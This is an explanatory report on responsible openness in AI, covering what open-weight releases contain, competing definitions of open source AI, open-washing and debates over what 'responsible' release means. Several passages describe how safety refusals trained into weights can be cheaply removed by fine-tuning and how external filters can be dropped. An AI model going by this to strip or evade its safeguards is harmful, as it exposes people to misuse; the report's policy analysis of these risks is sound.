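# Responsible openness in AI: what it means and how it can be defined, realised and sustained

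## What is released when an AI model is made open

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) can keep a model on their own computers and let customers use it over the internet, or they can publish it for anyone to download. A published model runs on other people's machines, under their control, and its developer cannot take it back. Responsible openness is the attempt to say when and how developers should publish models so that researchers, businesses and public bodies benefit without exposing everyone else to serious harm. The arguments about it range from the wording of licences to the risk of AI-assisted attacks, and nearly all of them depend on what a model consists of and what changes once other people have a copy.

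### Training and fine-tuning

The models discussed here are general-purpose ones, the kind behind chatbots and coding assistants. Each is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of different strengths. The numbers that represent these strengths are the model's weights. Downloadable models range from under 1 billion weights to nearly 3 trillion, according to *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026).

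An algorithm, not a programmer, sets the weights during training. The developer first collects and cleans a vast amount of text, images and other material, much of it from the internet. During pre-training, the next stage, the network processes billions or trillions of examples, and the algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error whenever the output is wrong. Language models are mostly trained to predict the next fragment of a text at this stage. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a government-backed survey of the evidence, pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

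Pre-training yields a base model, which can continue almost any text but makes a poor assistant. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights again to make the model more usable. The developer trains it further on a much smaller set of good answers, or rewards outputs that people or automatic checks rate highly. Developers also use this stage to train the model to refuse some requests, such as for help with building a weapon. Fine-tuning is cheap compared with pre-training. Bengio and colleagues cite a reported figure of about $10,000 for fine-tuning one model from the Chinese company DeepSeek on the outputs of another. Anyone who downloads a model's weights gets the result of the expensive pre-training for free and can then redo the cheap fine-tuning, which accounts for most of the appeal of open-weight models and much of the worry about them.

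A model is only part of a product. ChatGPT, for instance, combines several OpenAI models with a chat window, web access and software that processes inputs and outputs. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024), the proceedings of a workshop of some 40 specialists, stresses the difference between a model and a system because safety depends heavily on the system around the model and on where people use it. When a developer publishes only the weights, whoever runs the model has to supply the surrounding software or do without it.

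### The parts of a release

*The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) lists 17 components that a complete release could contain. The table groups them under eight headings, drawing partly on the component guide in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023).

| Part | What it is | What an outsider can do with it |
|---|---|---|
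| Weights | The numbers that training produced | Run the model, fine-tune it, probe how it works inside |
| Architecture | The plan of the network: its layers and how they connect | Load the weights, or build a new network on the same plan |
| Running code | The program that passes a request through the network and returns the output | Use the model as its developer does and repeat the developer's tests |
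| Training code | The program that sets the weights, with its settings | Check how training went, or train the same design on other data |
| Training data | The material behind the weights, ideally with the code that cleaned it | Look for bias or private details; with the training code and enough computing power, rebuild a similar model |
| Evaluation results | Test scores, ideally with the test questions and code | Compare models and check the developer's claims |
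| Documentation | A technical report, plus short "cards" on the uses and limits of the model and its data | Judge what the model suits and where it is likely to fail |
| Licence | The legal terms on each part | Know what use, change and resale the owner permits |

Most developers publish the weights and architecture with some documentation, but keep the training code and data private. A small team can use such a release to adapt the model to a minority language or to medical note-taking, and a security researcher can look for flaws in it. But without the training code and a full account of the data, an auditor who finds a bias cannot trace where it entered. This is the main complaint about weights-only releases from the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source software.

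Some developers publish nearly everything. The technical report *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a model from a Swiss public consortium, which released the weights and the training and evaluation code under Apache 2.0, a common and permissive software licence. The consortium also identifies the exact version of every training dataset it used. All of this data is public, though outsiders must get some of it from the original providers.

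Licences cause a surprising amount of trouble. White and colleagues cite a count in which about 65% of the models and 72% of the datasets on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, had no licence, which leaves a careful company unsure whether it may use them. They also argue that developers have been using the wrong kind of licence for model weights, because Apache 2.0 and similar licences cover code, whereas weights are data. No court has yet tested what happens if the owner of a widely used model starts to demand royalties.

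### Hosted and downloaded models

When someone uses a model through a company's service, the model runs on the company's computers and the user receives only the answer. The company can log the exchange, block a request or an answer, close an account, or quickly replace the model with a corrected one. The level of access varies, but the company always keeps the weights. Some companies offer only an app, others let customers' own programs send requests through an application programming interface (API), and a few also let customers fine-tune the model through the API.

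Users of a downloaded model need not send any of this traffic through the developer. A hospital can run the model on its own servers so that patient records never leave the premises, and a fraudster can run it at home without the developer seeing. White and colleagues list five properties that set open models apart, including local use, easier customisation and the impossibility of monitoring. Each of the five is both a benefit and a risk. The benefits and risks seem hard to separate, since running the model locally gives both the hospital and the fraudster their privacy.

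The line between open-weight and closed models is less sharp in practice, because many people use open-weight models through a hosting service. Gillin reports that open-weight models' share of traffic at Vercel, a cloud company that passes customers' requests on to many different models, rose from 7% in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026. A firm that hosts an open-weight model can monitor and filter its use much as a closed developer would. But a user who dislikes the filtering can switch to another host, or download the weights and run the model without one.

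### Why nobody can undo a release

Model weights are files that can be copied perfectly. If a developer regrets a release, a hosting platform such as Hugging Face can delete the page. Bengio and colleagues think this is a real obstacle for casual users, but it does not remove copies that people have already saved or posted elsewhere. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary*, a policy paper from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, that open-weight models "come with no undo button".

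Users of a downloaded model can keep the version they tested for as long as they like, whereas a company can retire a hosted model that others have built on. But faults are harder to correct once a model has been downloaded. The developer of a hosted model can repair it once for everybody, while the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a better version and hope that people switch. Until they do, every product built on the old version keeps its faults. Some faults are also hard to repair in any model. Basdevant and colleagues give the example of training material that turns out to be fraudulent, or whose owner withdraws consent. There seems to be no simple way to remove one piece of information from a model short of training it again.

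Making a model open weakens its safeguards most of all. Filters that sit outside the model work only if the person running it chooses to keep them. Refusals that the developer trained into the weights are harder to remove, but further training can reverse them for a small fraction of the original budget. Özcan and colleagues point to research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safeguards while fine-tuning it for a harmless purpose, and standard tests often missed the change.

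Developers can remove dangerous material from the data before training, which leaves less for hostile fine-tuning to recover. According to Bengio and colleagues, this resists such fine-tuning about ten times as well as defences added after training, though it may also remove useful knowledge. Developers can also test a model by fine-tuning it for harmful purposes themselves. OpenAI did this before it published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, and reported that they stayed below its threshold for high capability. Such a test covers only the methods the testers tried, and researchers still have no reliable way to measure how well a safeguard will withstand other methods.

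### What open source means for software, and where the analogy fails

The vocabulary of this debate comes from software, where it has a settled meaning. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a program called a compiler turns it into the binary file that a computer runs. Open source software comes with its source code and a licence that lets anyone use, study, modify and share it for any purpose. The term "open source" dates from 1998, and White and colleagues quote an estimate that 96% of the world's code bases now contain some open source software.

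A model has no obvious source code in this sense. In the thread *Proposal to handle Data Openness in the Open Source AI definition*, a contributor to the Open Source Initiative's forum compared losing every working copy of PostgreSQL, a widely used database program, with losing every copy of the weights of Llama, Meta's family of models. Anyone with PostgreSQL's source code could compile it again at once, but nobody outside Meta could rebuild Llama, because nobody outside has the data and the code. On this view, the data and training code are the source and the weights are the compiled product, so a developer who publishes only weights has published no source. Marcus, in *Open-source is NOT the same as open-weight*, similarly argues that models released only as weights are neither transparent nor fully customisable.

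The argument is good where the aim is to study a model, but weaker where the aim is to change it. A programmer needs the source code to alter a compiled program, but someone altering a model usually fine-tunes the weights and never looks at the data. Basdevant and colleagues leave open whether the dataset or the model itself should be called the source, and the scale of fine-tuning suggests that this is a fair question. Developers have built more than 170,000 variants of Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, mostly without access to its training data.

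AI models also differ from software in the cost of rebuilding them. An ordinary computer can compile PostgreSQL in a few minutes. Even with all of Meta's data and code, the forum contributor would need a data centre to rebuild Llama, and would probably get a similar model rather than the same one. Permission to rebuild a model is of little use to people who cannot afford the computing. People therefore still disagree about how much a developer must publish before a model counts as open source.

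### Who publishes, and why

Chinese companies publish the strongest open-weight models. On 3 December 2026, the strongest was Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were released on 4 November, and the strongest American one was Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts Kimi roughly three months behind the best closed models and Ergo roughly six. Qwen, Kimi and DeepSeek models also make up the majority of the most popular models on Hugging Face, which now hosts over 3 million, according to a survey by the company that the Chinese news site 凤凰网 summarised in *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026).

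Most of those millions of models are rarely downloaded. An earlier Hugging Face survey, which the financial news site 华尔街见闻 covered in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), found that 85.6% of the models had fewer than 200 downloads in total. Among models of known size, those with under 1 billion weights accounted for 83% of downloads, and those with over 100 billion for 1%. The largest models, which dominate the safety debate, therefore make up a small share of downloads, though this understates their use, since one copy on a hosting company's servers can serve thousands of people.

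Publishing something so expensive looks odd as business, and developers do it for different reasons. The plainest case is hardware. In the first seven months of 2026 the chip makers Nvidia and AMD each put more than 200 new models on Hugging Face, more than anyone else in America, many of them tuned to the company's own chips. Hugging Face's analysts regard these models partly as showcases for the hardware. (Nvidia has since bought Hugging Face, for nearly $13 billion, so the platform's more recent figures come from an interested party.)

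For a company that sells models, the return is less direct. DeepSeek charges for hosted use of models that anyone may download, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) records that the company at least doubled its output price in August 2026. A free download presumably attracts developers who would never have signed a contract, and some of them later pay the maker to run the model for them. Outsiders also find faults and make improvements at no cost to the company. And a cheap alternative hurts rivals. For a million tokens (fragments of text) of output, 凤凰网 gives list prices of $4.40 for GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and $50 for Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5.

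Other developers publish on principle or as a public service. The Swiss consortium behind Apertus is one example. Özcan and colleagues found another among the makers of the ten most downloaded text models in mid-2025, a company whose stated mission was to open the most advanced models to all. Developers' policies can also change. OpenAI released the weights of GPT-2 in 2019 but did not release another open-weight language model until gpt-oss, six years later.

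A developer's reasons for releasing a model probably also affect how much it publishes. A chip maker loses little by showing how it trained a model, while a company that makes its money from models has reason to keep its data and methods secret. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, gives Nvidia's Nemotron family 83% on its openness index and most of the leading Chinese open-weight models less than 50%. These scores are consistent with this explanation, but worries about copyright in the training data could produce the same pattern.

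## Which AI systems count as open: the competing definitions

An openness index can rank models, but it does not set a threshold for calling a model open source. People want a threshold because the label attracts developers and customers, and because European law exempts some open source models from certain duties. The Open Source Initiative set one in October 2024. Some critics think it requires too little of developers and others think it requires too much, while several groups of researchers would rather grade or describe releases than classify them as open source or not.

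### The Open Source AI Definition

More than 100 people from 27 countries took part in the drafting, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev*. Version 1.0 takes its four freedoms from the free software movement. The terms of an open source AI system must let anyone:

- use it for any purpose without asking permission
- study how it works and inspect its parts
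- modify it for any purpose, including to change its output
- share it, modified or not, for any purpose.

A permissive licence does not secure these freedoms by itself. The Open Source Initiative says users also need "the preferred form to make modifications to the system", which for an ordinary program is the source code. For a machine-learning system, the definition requires three things.

The developer must publish the weights and any other learned settings. It must also publish the complete code for training and running the system, including the code that processed and filtered the data. Finally, it must provide "data information", which means "sufficiently detailed information about the data" for a skilled person to "build a substantially equivalent system". This includes a full description of all the data, covering where it came from and how the developer selected, labelled and filtered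 it. It also includes a list of all the public data and all the data that others can get from third parties, even for a fee, and where to get it.

The definition does not require developers to publish their training data. A hospital could train a diagnostic model on patient records, describe the records carefully, keep them private and still call the model open source. A company that publishes only weights cannot call its model open source, however permissive the licence. It cannot call them "open source weights" either, because the definition sets the same requirements for a single component as for a whole system.

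The data rule is hard to enforce. The definition contains no test for whether information is "sufficiently detailed" or a rebuilt system "substantially equivalent". The obvious test is to rebuild the model from the description, but few outsiders could afford to do this for a leading model, and none could do it if the original data is private and has no substitute. In practice, someone reads the description and decides whether it looks thorough.

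### Is the training data part of the source?

Critics objected almost at once. FOSS Force (2025), a news site for the open source community, lists three main complaints: that the definition does not require open training data, that nobody should apply the term "open source" to AI at all, and that doing so would dilute its meaning for software. The complaint about data has had the most attention. The argument behind it goes roughly like this:

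1. Open source gives everyone the same ability to study and change a system as its makers have.
2. To have that ability, people need the source, meaning the form in which the makers themselves would change the system.
3. The makers of a model shape its behaviour largely by choosing and cleaning the training data, so the data is part of the source.
4. A description of the data is no substitute for it, just as a description of a program is no substitute for its code.
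5. A system whose data is secret is therefore not open source.

The Open Source Initiative bases its own definition on the first two premises but rejects the third. Its explanatory document, *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, argues that training data matters for studying a model, but that practitioners do not necessarily use it when they modify one. The many variants of Qwen support the claim about modification.

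However, most people who adapt a model also do without its training code. The initiative's slides for the OSPO Alliance (2025), a network of people who manage open source in organisations, record the same point from critics who consider the definition too strict, and who argue that thousands of adaptations of Llama show that nobody needs the training code to build on a model. Defining the source as whatever people use to adapt a model would require little more than the weights, while defining it as whatever the original makers could use would include the data. Version 1.0 falls between these definitions, and the idea of a preferred form does not seem enough to justify that choice.

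The freedom to study is harder still to reconcile with secret training data. In the Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026), Katie Steen-James describes an experiment on OLMo, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle. Researchers added new information to the training data and tracked how the model memorised and forgot it. She presents this as research that only open source AI makes possible. But the researchers had the full training dataset and copies of the weights from different stages of training. A model can qualify as open source under version 1.0 without releasing its dataset, so the example supports the definition's critics at least as much as the definition itself.

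Other defenders of the definition argue that requiring developers to release their training data would create privacy and copyright problems. Such a rule could reward a hospital for publishing patient records. Copyright affects many more models, and Felix Reda, of the code-sharing platform GitHub, defends data information on this ground. Someone who publishes open source software normally owns the code or has permission to pass it on, whereas model developers often train on other people's work. European copyright law lets them copy much of it for text and data mining, but does not let them republish it. All Things Open, an American open source conference and publisher, has also published a defence of data information as a way to help others reproduce a system without breaking the law.

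Consent can also be a reason not to publish training data. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, the Māori language. Its licence keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. To meet a definition that required publishing the recordings, the broadcaster would have to break its promise to those communities, and it could not recall the recordings if a speaker later objected.

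These are good reasons for not publishing some data, but they do not show that an outsider without the data can study the system as its makers can. The Free Software Foundation, which has campaigned for users' freedoms since the 1980s, distinguishes between whether an application is free and whether using it can be justified. The slides quote its view that an application trained on personal medical data would be "nonfree", but that using it "could be ethically excusable". Bradley Kuhn of the Software Freedom Conservancy, another advocacy group, did not yet know whether publicly available training sets were the only way to respect users' rights, and expected a reasonable answer to take at least a decade.

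The foundation's position is more consistent, but a stricter definition would exclude some of the most valuable uses of AI. According to the slides, none of the top commercial releases meets even version 1.0. OLMo and the Swiss model Apertus weaken the practical objection for general language models, because their makers built them with data that they could publish or that others could obtain.

### Revisions and rivals since 2024

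The Open Source Initiative has discussed changing its definition. A 2025 conference session, All Things Open's *12 Months After OSAID v.1* (2025), was advertised as including news of recommendations to the initiative's board for an updated version. Version 1.0 was still current in November 2026, when the initiative's *Open Source AI Salons* (2026) reported on the first of a series of meetings about the definition's future.

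Others want new labels. *Open Source 2.0*, a session at the European developers' conference FOSDEM, presented the Open Weight Definition, a separate standard for models with published weights but undisclosed data. It also covered efforts to add data to the older definition of open source software. If both were adopted, a model released without its data could no longer be called "open source" but would have a respectable label of its own, "open weight".

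The session's organisers also go too far in claiming that the 2024 definition describes open-weight models better than it describes open source AI. The definition requires the complete training code as well as data information, and Mozilla's survey of sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 found none that supplied the required data recipe. The definition is therefore stricter than open weights, even if it is weaker than its critics would like.

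### From a single line to classes and components

Under a pass-or-fail definition, a model that lacks one script fails just as a model that nobody outside the company has seen does. The Model Openness Framework gives more information by separating completeness from openness, which people usually treat as the same thing. Completeness is how many of the 17 components a developer publishes, and openness is whether each comes with a licence that leaves people free to use it. White and colleagues sort releases into three classes, each of which includes everything in the class below it.

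| Class | What the developer must publish | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| III: Open Model | Architecture, final weights, technical report, evaluation results, model card, data card (sample outputs optional) | Using, adapting and redistributing the model |
| II: Open Tooling | Also the code for training, running and evaluating the model, the evaluation data and supporting libraries | Checking the developer's test results and fixing faults |
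| I: Open Science | Also a full research paper, the training datasets, the code that processed them and weights saved during training (extra metadata optional) | Following the model's development and trying to reproduce it |

The framework still sets a minimum. A release that lacks any required part of Class III is not open at all, and a component under a restrictive licence counts as missing. White and colleagues count GPT-J, an early model from the research group EleutherAI, as open because it carries the Apache 2.0 licence. They exclude BLOOM, a multilingual model from the international research project BigScience, because its licence forbids certain uses. Such a model is "source-available", meaning that people can see and download it but cannot use it however they like.

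The framework and the Open Source Initiative also relax the data requirement in opposite ways. Class I requires that outsiders can get the training data, but accepts any licence or none. The initiative allows the data to stay private as long as the information about it is under open terms. The framework's rule is better for an auditor who wants to search the data for bias, but a hospital that trains a model on private records can meet only the initiative's rule.

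Both schemes cover only the model. The first Columbia Convening, the 2024 workshop of some 40 specialists, also considered the layers beneath and above it. Basdevant and colleagues describe an AI system as a stack. The bottom layer is infrastructure, which includes chips, storage and the software that runs them. The middle layer is the model, with its datasets, code and weights. The top layer is the product, which includes the user interface, the standing instructions to the model and the records of how people use it. Each part can have its own documentation, safeguards and licence.

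The participants set no minimum for calling a system open because they wanted people to ask which parts need to be open for which purpose. They list 15 possible purposes, from reproducible research to cheaper public procurement. Someone studying how a model learns needs weights from several stages of training, while a city trying to avoid dependence on one supplier may need only the final weights and a usable licence. This approach is useful for planning a release, but it cannot settle whether a company's system should be called open.

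In *Unbundling AI Openness*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma propose a matrix of openness designed for governments to act on. They borrow the term "unbundling" from telecommunications, where regulators made phone companies share parts of their networks with competitors. The matrix has separate entries for data, weights, source code, documentation and operating records, infrastructure, and governance and safety mechanisms, each of which can be open, closed or somewhere between. A regulator could then require documentation of a medical model while allowing its weights to stay private.

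They also describe five configurations: fully open, partially open, transparent but restricted, opaque with controlled access, and fully closed. "Transparent but restricted" means that the developer publicly explains its methods but limits access to the data or weights. These names are useful, but they come close to restoring the single scale that the matrix was meant to replace, and "partially open" covers many different kinds of release. The entries in the matrix also depend on who fills them in. Nobel and colleagues give Meta's Llama as an example of weights under permissive terms, whereas White and colleagues reject the Llama 2 licence because it restricts use.

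### What openness means outside software

The idea of openness in all these schemes comes from software and open science. In *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI*, Paris, Moon and Guo (2025) considered a wider range of fields. They collected 224,123 abstracts of academic articles about something "open", used a statistical method to group them into 80 topics, and picked out 98 concepts, including open markets, open universities and open surgery. They then gathered at least five formal definitions of each concept and analysed what the definitions had in common.

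Paris and colleagues identify three themes in openness. Interactivity covers access, inspection, distribution, reuse and collaboration. Freedom covers the removal of obstacles and outside control, and the absence of a solid boundary. Inclusiveness covers fairness, diversity and democratisation. They also distinguish definitions based on the properties of the open thing, on what people can do with it, and on its hoped-for effects. The Open Source AI Definition mostly concerns what people can do. It mentions collaborative improvement as a benefit, but a model can qualify even if the company built it in secret and refuses every outside contribution.

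The comparison also shows that openness can create risks. An open fracture exposes a broken bone to infection, and open weights expose a model to further attacks, since attackers who can inspect its internals can use methods that do not work when those internals are hidden. Advocates of open AI tend to use the word "open" only in its positive senses. However, a taxonomy this broad is of little help in deciding whether a particular release should be labelled open. It is more useful for raising questions that the software tradition leaves out, such as who took part in building the model and who can use it.

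### Where the verdicts differ

The table applies the schemes to five models. The Open Source Initiative counts OLMo as open source AI, and White and colleagues classified BLOOM. The other entries follow from the published criteria and what each developer released. The Columbia stack has no pass mark, so the table lists the main published parts.

| Model | Open Source AI Definition | Model Openness Framework | Columbia stack | *Unbundling* level | Taxonomy of 98 concepts |
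|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | Open source | Class I | Datasets, code, weights from many stages | Fully open | Easy to inspect and reuse |
| Apertus 1.5 | Probably open source | At least Class II | Code, weights, exact list of public datasets | Fully open | Easy to inspect and reuse |
| BLOOM | Not open source: the licence forbids some uses | No class: source-available | Code and weights, with a restrictive licence | Partially open | Collaborative, but not neutral about use |
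| DeepSeek-R1 | Not open source: too little data information, no full training code | Class III only if its report counts as a data card | Weights, code to run them, technical report | Partially open | Easy to reuse, hard to inspect fully |
| gpt-oss | Not open source, for the same reasons | Class III only if its model card also counts as a data card | Weights, code to run them, model card | Partially open | Easy to reuse, hard to inspect fully |

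The schemes agree about OLMo, and would presumably agree about Pythia, a set of 16 models from EleutherAI, which published 154 saved versions of each model and tools for reconstructing the exact order of the training data. The schemes disagree most about models that many people use. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss have permissive licences (MIT and Apache 2.0 respectively), so each counts as an "Open Model" on a generous reading of the framework, but the Open Source Initiative rejects both. Judging by Mozilla's survey, most leading releases of 2026 are probably in the same position.

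White and colleagues write that Class III includes everything needed to study and modify a model. The initiative says that weights and documentation are not enough to do either. The disagreement is partly about what "study" means. Someone with the weights can test a model and examine its internal workings, but cannot check whether a test question was in the training data.

BLOOM is an odd case because it gets no class, even though BigScience built it through one of the largest open collaborations in AI, which Paris and colleagues offer as a model of how to involve outsiders. Meanwhile gpt-oss, which OpenAI developed privately and documented far less fully, might get one. Some earlier researchers who put releases on a gradient did count BLOOM as open. BLOOM is excluded here because its licence restricts some uses to prevent harm, and the Open Source AI Definition disqualifies any model with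 such restrictions, whatever the motive. A developer who thinks responsibility requires use restrictions must either stop calling the model "open source" or persuade others to change what the term means.

### Open-washing and how to measure it

Open-washing is calling a system open while withholding what others need to examine or rebuild it. The usual example is a company that announces an "open source" model but publishes only the weights, under its own licence. White and colleagues describe licences that forbid people to train other models on a model's outputs, and others that require users to negotiate new terms once some condition is met. They also found that some developers fine-tune a model that has a restrictive licence and publish the result under Apache 2.0, which they have no right to do. Anyone who relies on the new licence may unknowingly break the original one.

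Researchers have mostly measured open-washing by scoring what developers publish. Basdevant and colleagues summarise *Opening up ChatGPT*, a project at Radboud University in the Netherlands that assesses chat models on 13 criteria. These cover whether the code, data and weights are available, how well the developer has documented them, and how people can access the model. The scores distinguish open, partly open and closed, so a model with public weights and secret data is not simply labelled open. The researchers found that many models inherit undocumented data from their base models, so a small team can publish everything it did and still not know all the data its model was trained on.

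Stanford University's *Foundation Model Transparency Index* scores developers on 100 indicators, which range from the labour behind the data to the distribution of the finished model. In the 2023 edition, developers of open models scored higher than developers of closed ones, largely because the closed developers disclosed so little about data, labour and computing power. EleutherAI objected that such scores encourage people to treat transparency as the goal rather than a means to ends such as accountability. A company could presumably earn many points for easy disclosures while withholding the one an auditor most needs.

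Mozilla's finding that none of sixteen releases supplied the data recipe is the most recent and starkest figure. The exact test is unclear, because Mozilla printed the ten criteria of the older software definition beside the result, and none of them concerns training data. The figure also measures what developers withheld, while open-washing requires a misleading claim as well, which a company does not make if it publishes weights and calls them "open-weight". To find out how common open-washing is, someone would have to choose a definition of open AI, then use it to compare each developer's advertising with its files and licences. Paris and colleagues likewise argue that it is hard to identify the fakes without agreement on what open AI is.

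Badges are unlikely to solve this for now. Under the Model Openness Framework, developers assess their own models. They enter each model's components and licences into an online tool, which checks the entries and issues a badge. Other people can dispute a false entry. White and colleagues rely on developers' honesty and on the damage a false claim would do to their reputation. That may work for a research group, but it seems a weak safeguard for a company with a large marketing budget.

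### What a definition of openness leaves undecided

None of these schemes sets a minimum standard for safety. The Open Source AI Definition guarantees the freedom to modify a system for any purpose, which includes removing its refusals. Nobel and colleagues include safety mechanisms in their matrix but grade only whether outsiders can examine and improve them. A developer could score well by publishing a full account of safeguards that do not work. Under these schemes, a future version of OLMo that was good at designing pathogens would count as just as open as the current one.

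Safety and completeness sometimes conflict. To meet version 1.0, a developer who removes dangerous material from the training data must publish the filtering code. Publishing it lets researchers check the filter, but may also help an attacker work out what to put back.

Openness also does not make a model useful. Paris and colleagues note that equal access is not the same as equity, because people differ in the computing power, skills and money they have to make use of a free download. The "skilled person" in the Open Source AI Definition already has all three. Even software developers have difficulty using open models. In a 2026 survey by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, 27% named the cost of computing and infrastructure as an obstacle, and only 12% reported no major difficulty (1,411 answers to this question).

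## What "responsible" adds to "open": four disagreements

Definitions of open AI don't cover safety or usefulness, so people who care about either often add the word "responsible". People were using "responsible" and "open" together by 2023, when Stanford researchers held a workshop on the subject (Stanford CRFM, *Recap of the Workshop on Responsible and Open Foundation Models*, 2023). The phrase has since acquired at least three meanings, and when a developer should keep a model private depends on which one is used.

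### Three uses of the phrase

In its strictest sense, "responsible openness" means that developers must show a model is safe before releasing it. Özcan and colleagues want developers to open their models "in proportion to demonstrated safety". A developer would first test a model against specific threats and then decide how widely to share it. The developer could present the evidence in a safety case, which sets out precise claims about the model's safety, the evidence for each, and the reasoning that connects them. If the developer cannot show that the model is safe, it stays private. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may never pass, and that most of the world would then have no access to them.

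Others use "responsible" to mean good practice. They mostly take publication for granted and ask how a developer should do it. *Near to Mid-term Risks and Opportunities of Open Source Generative AI* (2024) argues for "responsible open sourcing" in this sense, with measures that range from best practices to further technical research. GitHub's *Advancing responsible practices for open source AI* (2024) similarly welcomes a report on risk mitigation as a start on consolidating best practices. Chinese developers have made a looser commitment of the same kind. In December 2024, 17 companies including Alibaba and DeepSeek agreed to adopt "appropriate safety measures for open-source initiatives", according to *AI Safety in China* (2025), a review by the Beijing-based safety organisation Concordia AI.

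In *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI*, Smith, Patel and colleagues (2026) treat responsible openness as something people have to negotiate. In their view, no test can settle how open a model should be, because people disagree about what openness is for and whom it should protect.

Suppose a developer has documented a model thoroughly, but anyone can cheaply fine-tune it to help design toxins. Özcan and colleagues would call its release irresponsible. Someone who takes "responsible" to mean following good practice might approve, unless the accepted practices include a rule about when to stop. Smith and colleagues would want to know who took part in the decision and whose interests it served. Defining "responsible" as demonstrably safe gives an outsider the most to check, though people would first have to agree on how much safety is enough. That definition also leaves out whether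 the model is useful to the people it is meant to benefit.

### The workshop behind the four disagreements

Smith and colleagues base their account on a two-day workshop, which the US National Science Foundation funded with support from Mozilla. Seventy-five people registered, out of 88 who were invited and 12 others whom participants had nominated. Of those who registered, 41 worked mainly in academia, 15 in civil society or non-profit organisations, 11 in industry, 7 in government and 1 at a foundation. Most lived in the United States, and a few came from Brazil, France, Germany, Mexico, Nigeria and the United Kingdom.

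After a day of talks, the participants split into mixed groups of seven to nine and stayed in them for three sessions. They first described the world they wanted in ten years and AI's role in it. They then turned these visions into proposals for action under eight headings, such as standards, governance and funding. In the last session, they listed research questions.

The groups wanted much the same future, in which people share in prosperity, govern AI democratically, control their own data, keep their human relationships and do less damage to the environment. They saw openness as a foundation for this future and pictured AI as a digital commons, with open data, models, software and infrastructure under shared stewardship. Few people would object to this vision, but it leaves most decisions open, and conflicts appeared mostly when the groups proposed what to do.

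The researchers looked for recurring themes in photographs of the groups' sticky notes and in notes of the discussions. They identified a tension mainly where two proposals would be hard to reconcile, whether or not anyone had argued about them. The organisers had not staged a debate or pushed for consensus, which they thought would suppress minority views. A researcher who had helped lead the workshop did most of the analysis and discussed it with co-authors who had also taken part. This method can reveal conflicts that a polite discussion hides. But a sticky note may contain only a slogan, and the method cannot show how many participants held each view or how firmly.

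Smith and colleagues admit that their mostly American group did not reflect the worldwide communities concerned with open source and AI ethics, that their selection of participants may have biased the findings, and that the method does not allow statistical generalisation. Some groups also had to make the discussion less technical so that everyone could follow. Another limit is that the organisers looked for expertise in open source and in equity, human rights, justice or sustainability, and do not mention specialists in weapons or cyberattacks. This may be why the four tensions concern exploitation and exclusion more than the catastrophic misuse that worries Özcan and colleagues.

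### Is openness an end or a means?

Some proposals treated openness as good in itself, and others as good for what it brings, such as fairness or a wider spread of power. If releasing a model brought none of the hoped-for benefits, only someone who values openness in itself would still have a reason to publish it, perhaps because people are freer when they may inspect and change the software that affects them.

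Fewer people may value openness as an end in itself than their slogans suggest. One group wrote "open = inclusive... open = unbiased", which is a claim about the effects of openness, though it sounds like praise for openness itself. The claim is also wrong, because a model trained on biased data will still be biased even if its developer publishes everything about it, although outsiders will have a better chance of finding out why. Trivedi and Meysenburg (2024) treat openness more clearly as a means. The subtitle of *Openness in Artificial Intelligence Models*, their report for the American think tank New America, presents it as a key to making AI serve democratic values and the public interest.

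If openness is a means, something else might serve the same purpose. Seger and colleagues therefore look for other ways to share the most capable models, because they think the risks of publishing them may outweigh the benefits. A defender of openness as an end can fairly reply that no form of supervised access gives researchers the independence that a copy of the weights does, because the company can withdraw its permission to study a closed model.

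The reply shows that openness has some value of its own, but not that this value outweighs every harm. Many people value free speech for its own sake and still accept laws against incitement.

### Should people expect more of open models than of closed ones?

One action participants proposed was "Not imposing higher expectations (ethical, responsible) on open than [on] closed models." They feared that extra demands would burden developers, discourage contributions and slow the work. Smith and colleagues also cite research suggesting that many harms depend more on what a model can do and how many people can use it than on whether it is open. If an open model and a closed model can do equal damage, it seems unfair to expect more of the open model's developer.

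The demand is hard to reconcile with another aim. Some participants hoped to promote open models as ethically better than closed ones, which would make it hard to object when people hold open models to a higher standard.

"No higher expectations" can also mean either that open and closed models must stay within the same limit on expected harm or that their developers must carry out the same checks. A common limit is fair, but the same checks will not keep both kinds of model within it, because the developer of an open-weight model cannot monitor or correct it after release and so must find problems beforehand. In its guidance, the Partnership on AI (2024), a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and civil society groups, accordingly asks more of developers when a model is more capable or more widely available.

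At present, equal treatment could mean stricter checks for open models. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing certain closed models for cyber risk, but it reportedly did not yet cover open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* (August 2026). Özcan and colleagues had warned in 2025 that European rules might create a similar two-tier system. Anyone who wants equal expectations should presumably object to this gap as well. The workshop did not settle the matter, and its proposals ranged from a legal safe harbour for open developers to liability for foreseeable harm.

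### More releases or meaningful access?

Some participants thought openness was mainly a matter of developers publishing more models and datasets. There is a reasonable case for this view, since copying a published model costs almost nothing, skilled users can adapt it for everyone else, and a model has to exist before anyone can use it. Other participants thought that published models and datasets were worth little to people without the education or support to use them, and that responsible openness had to provide that education and support too.

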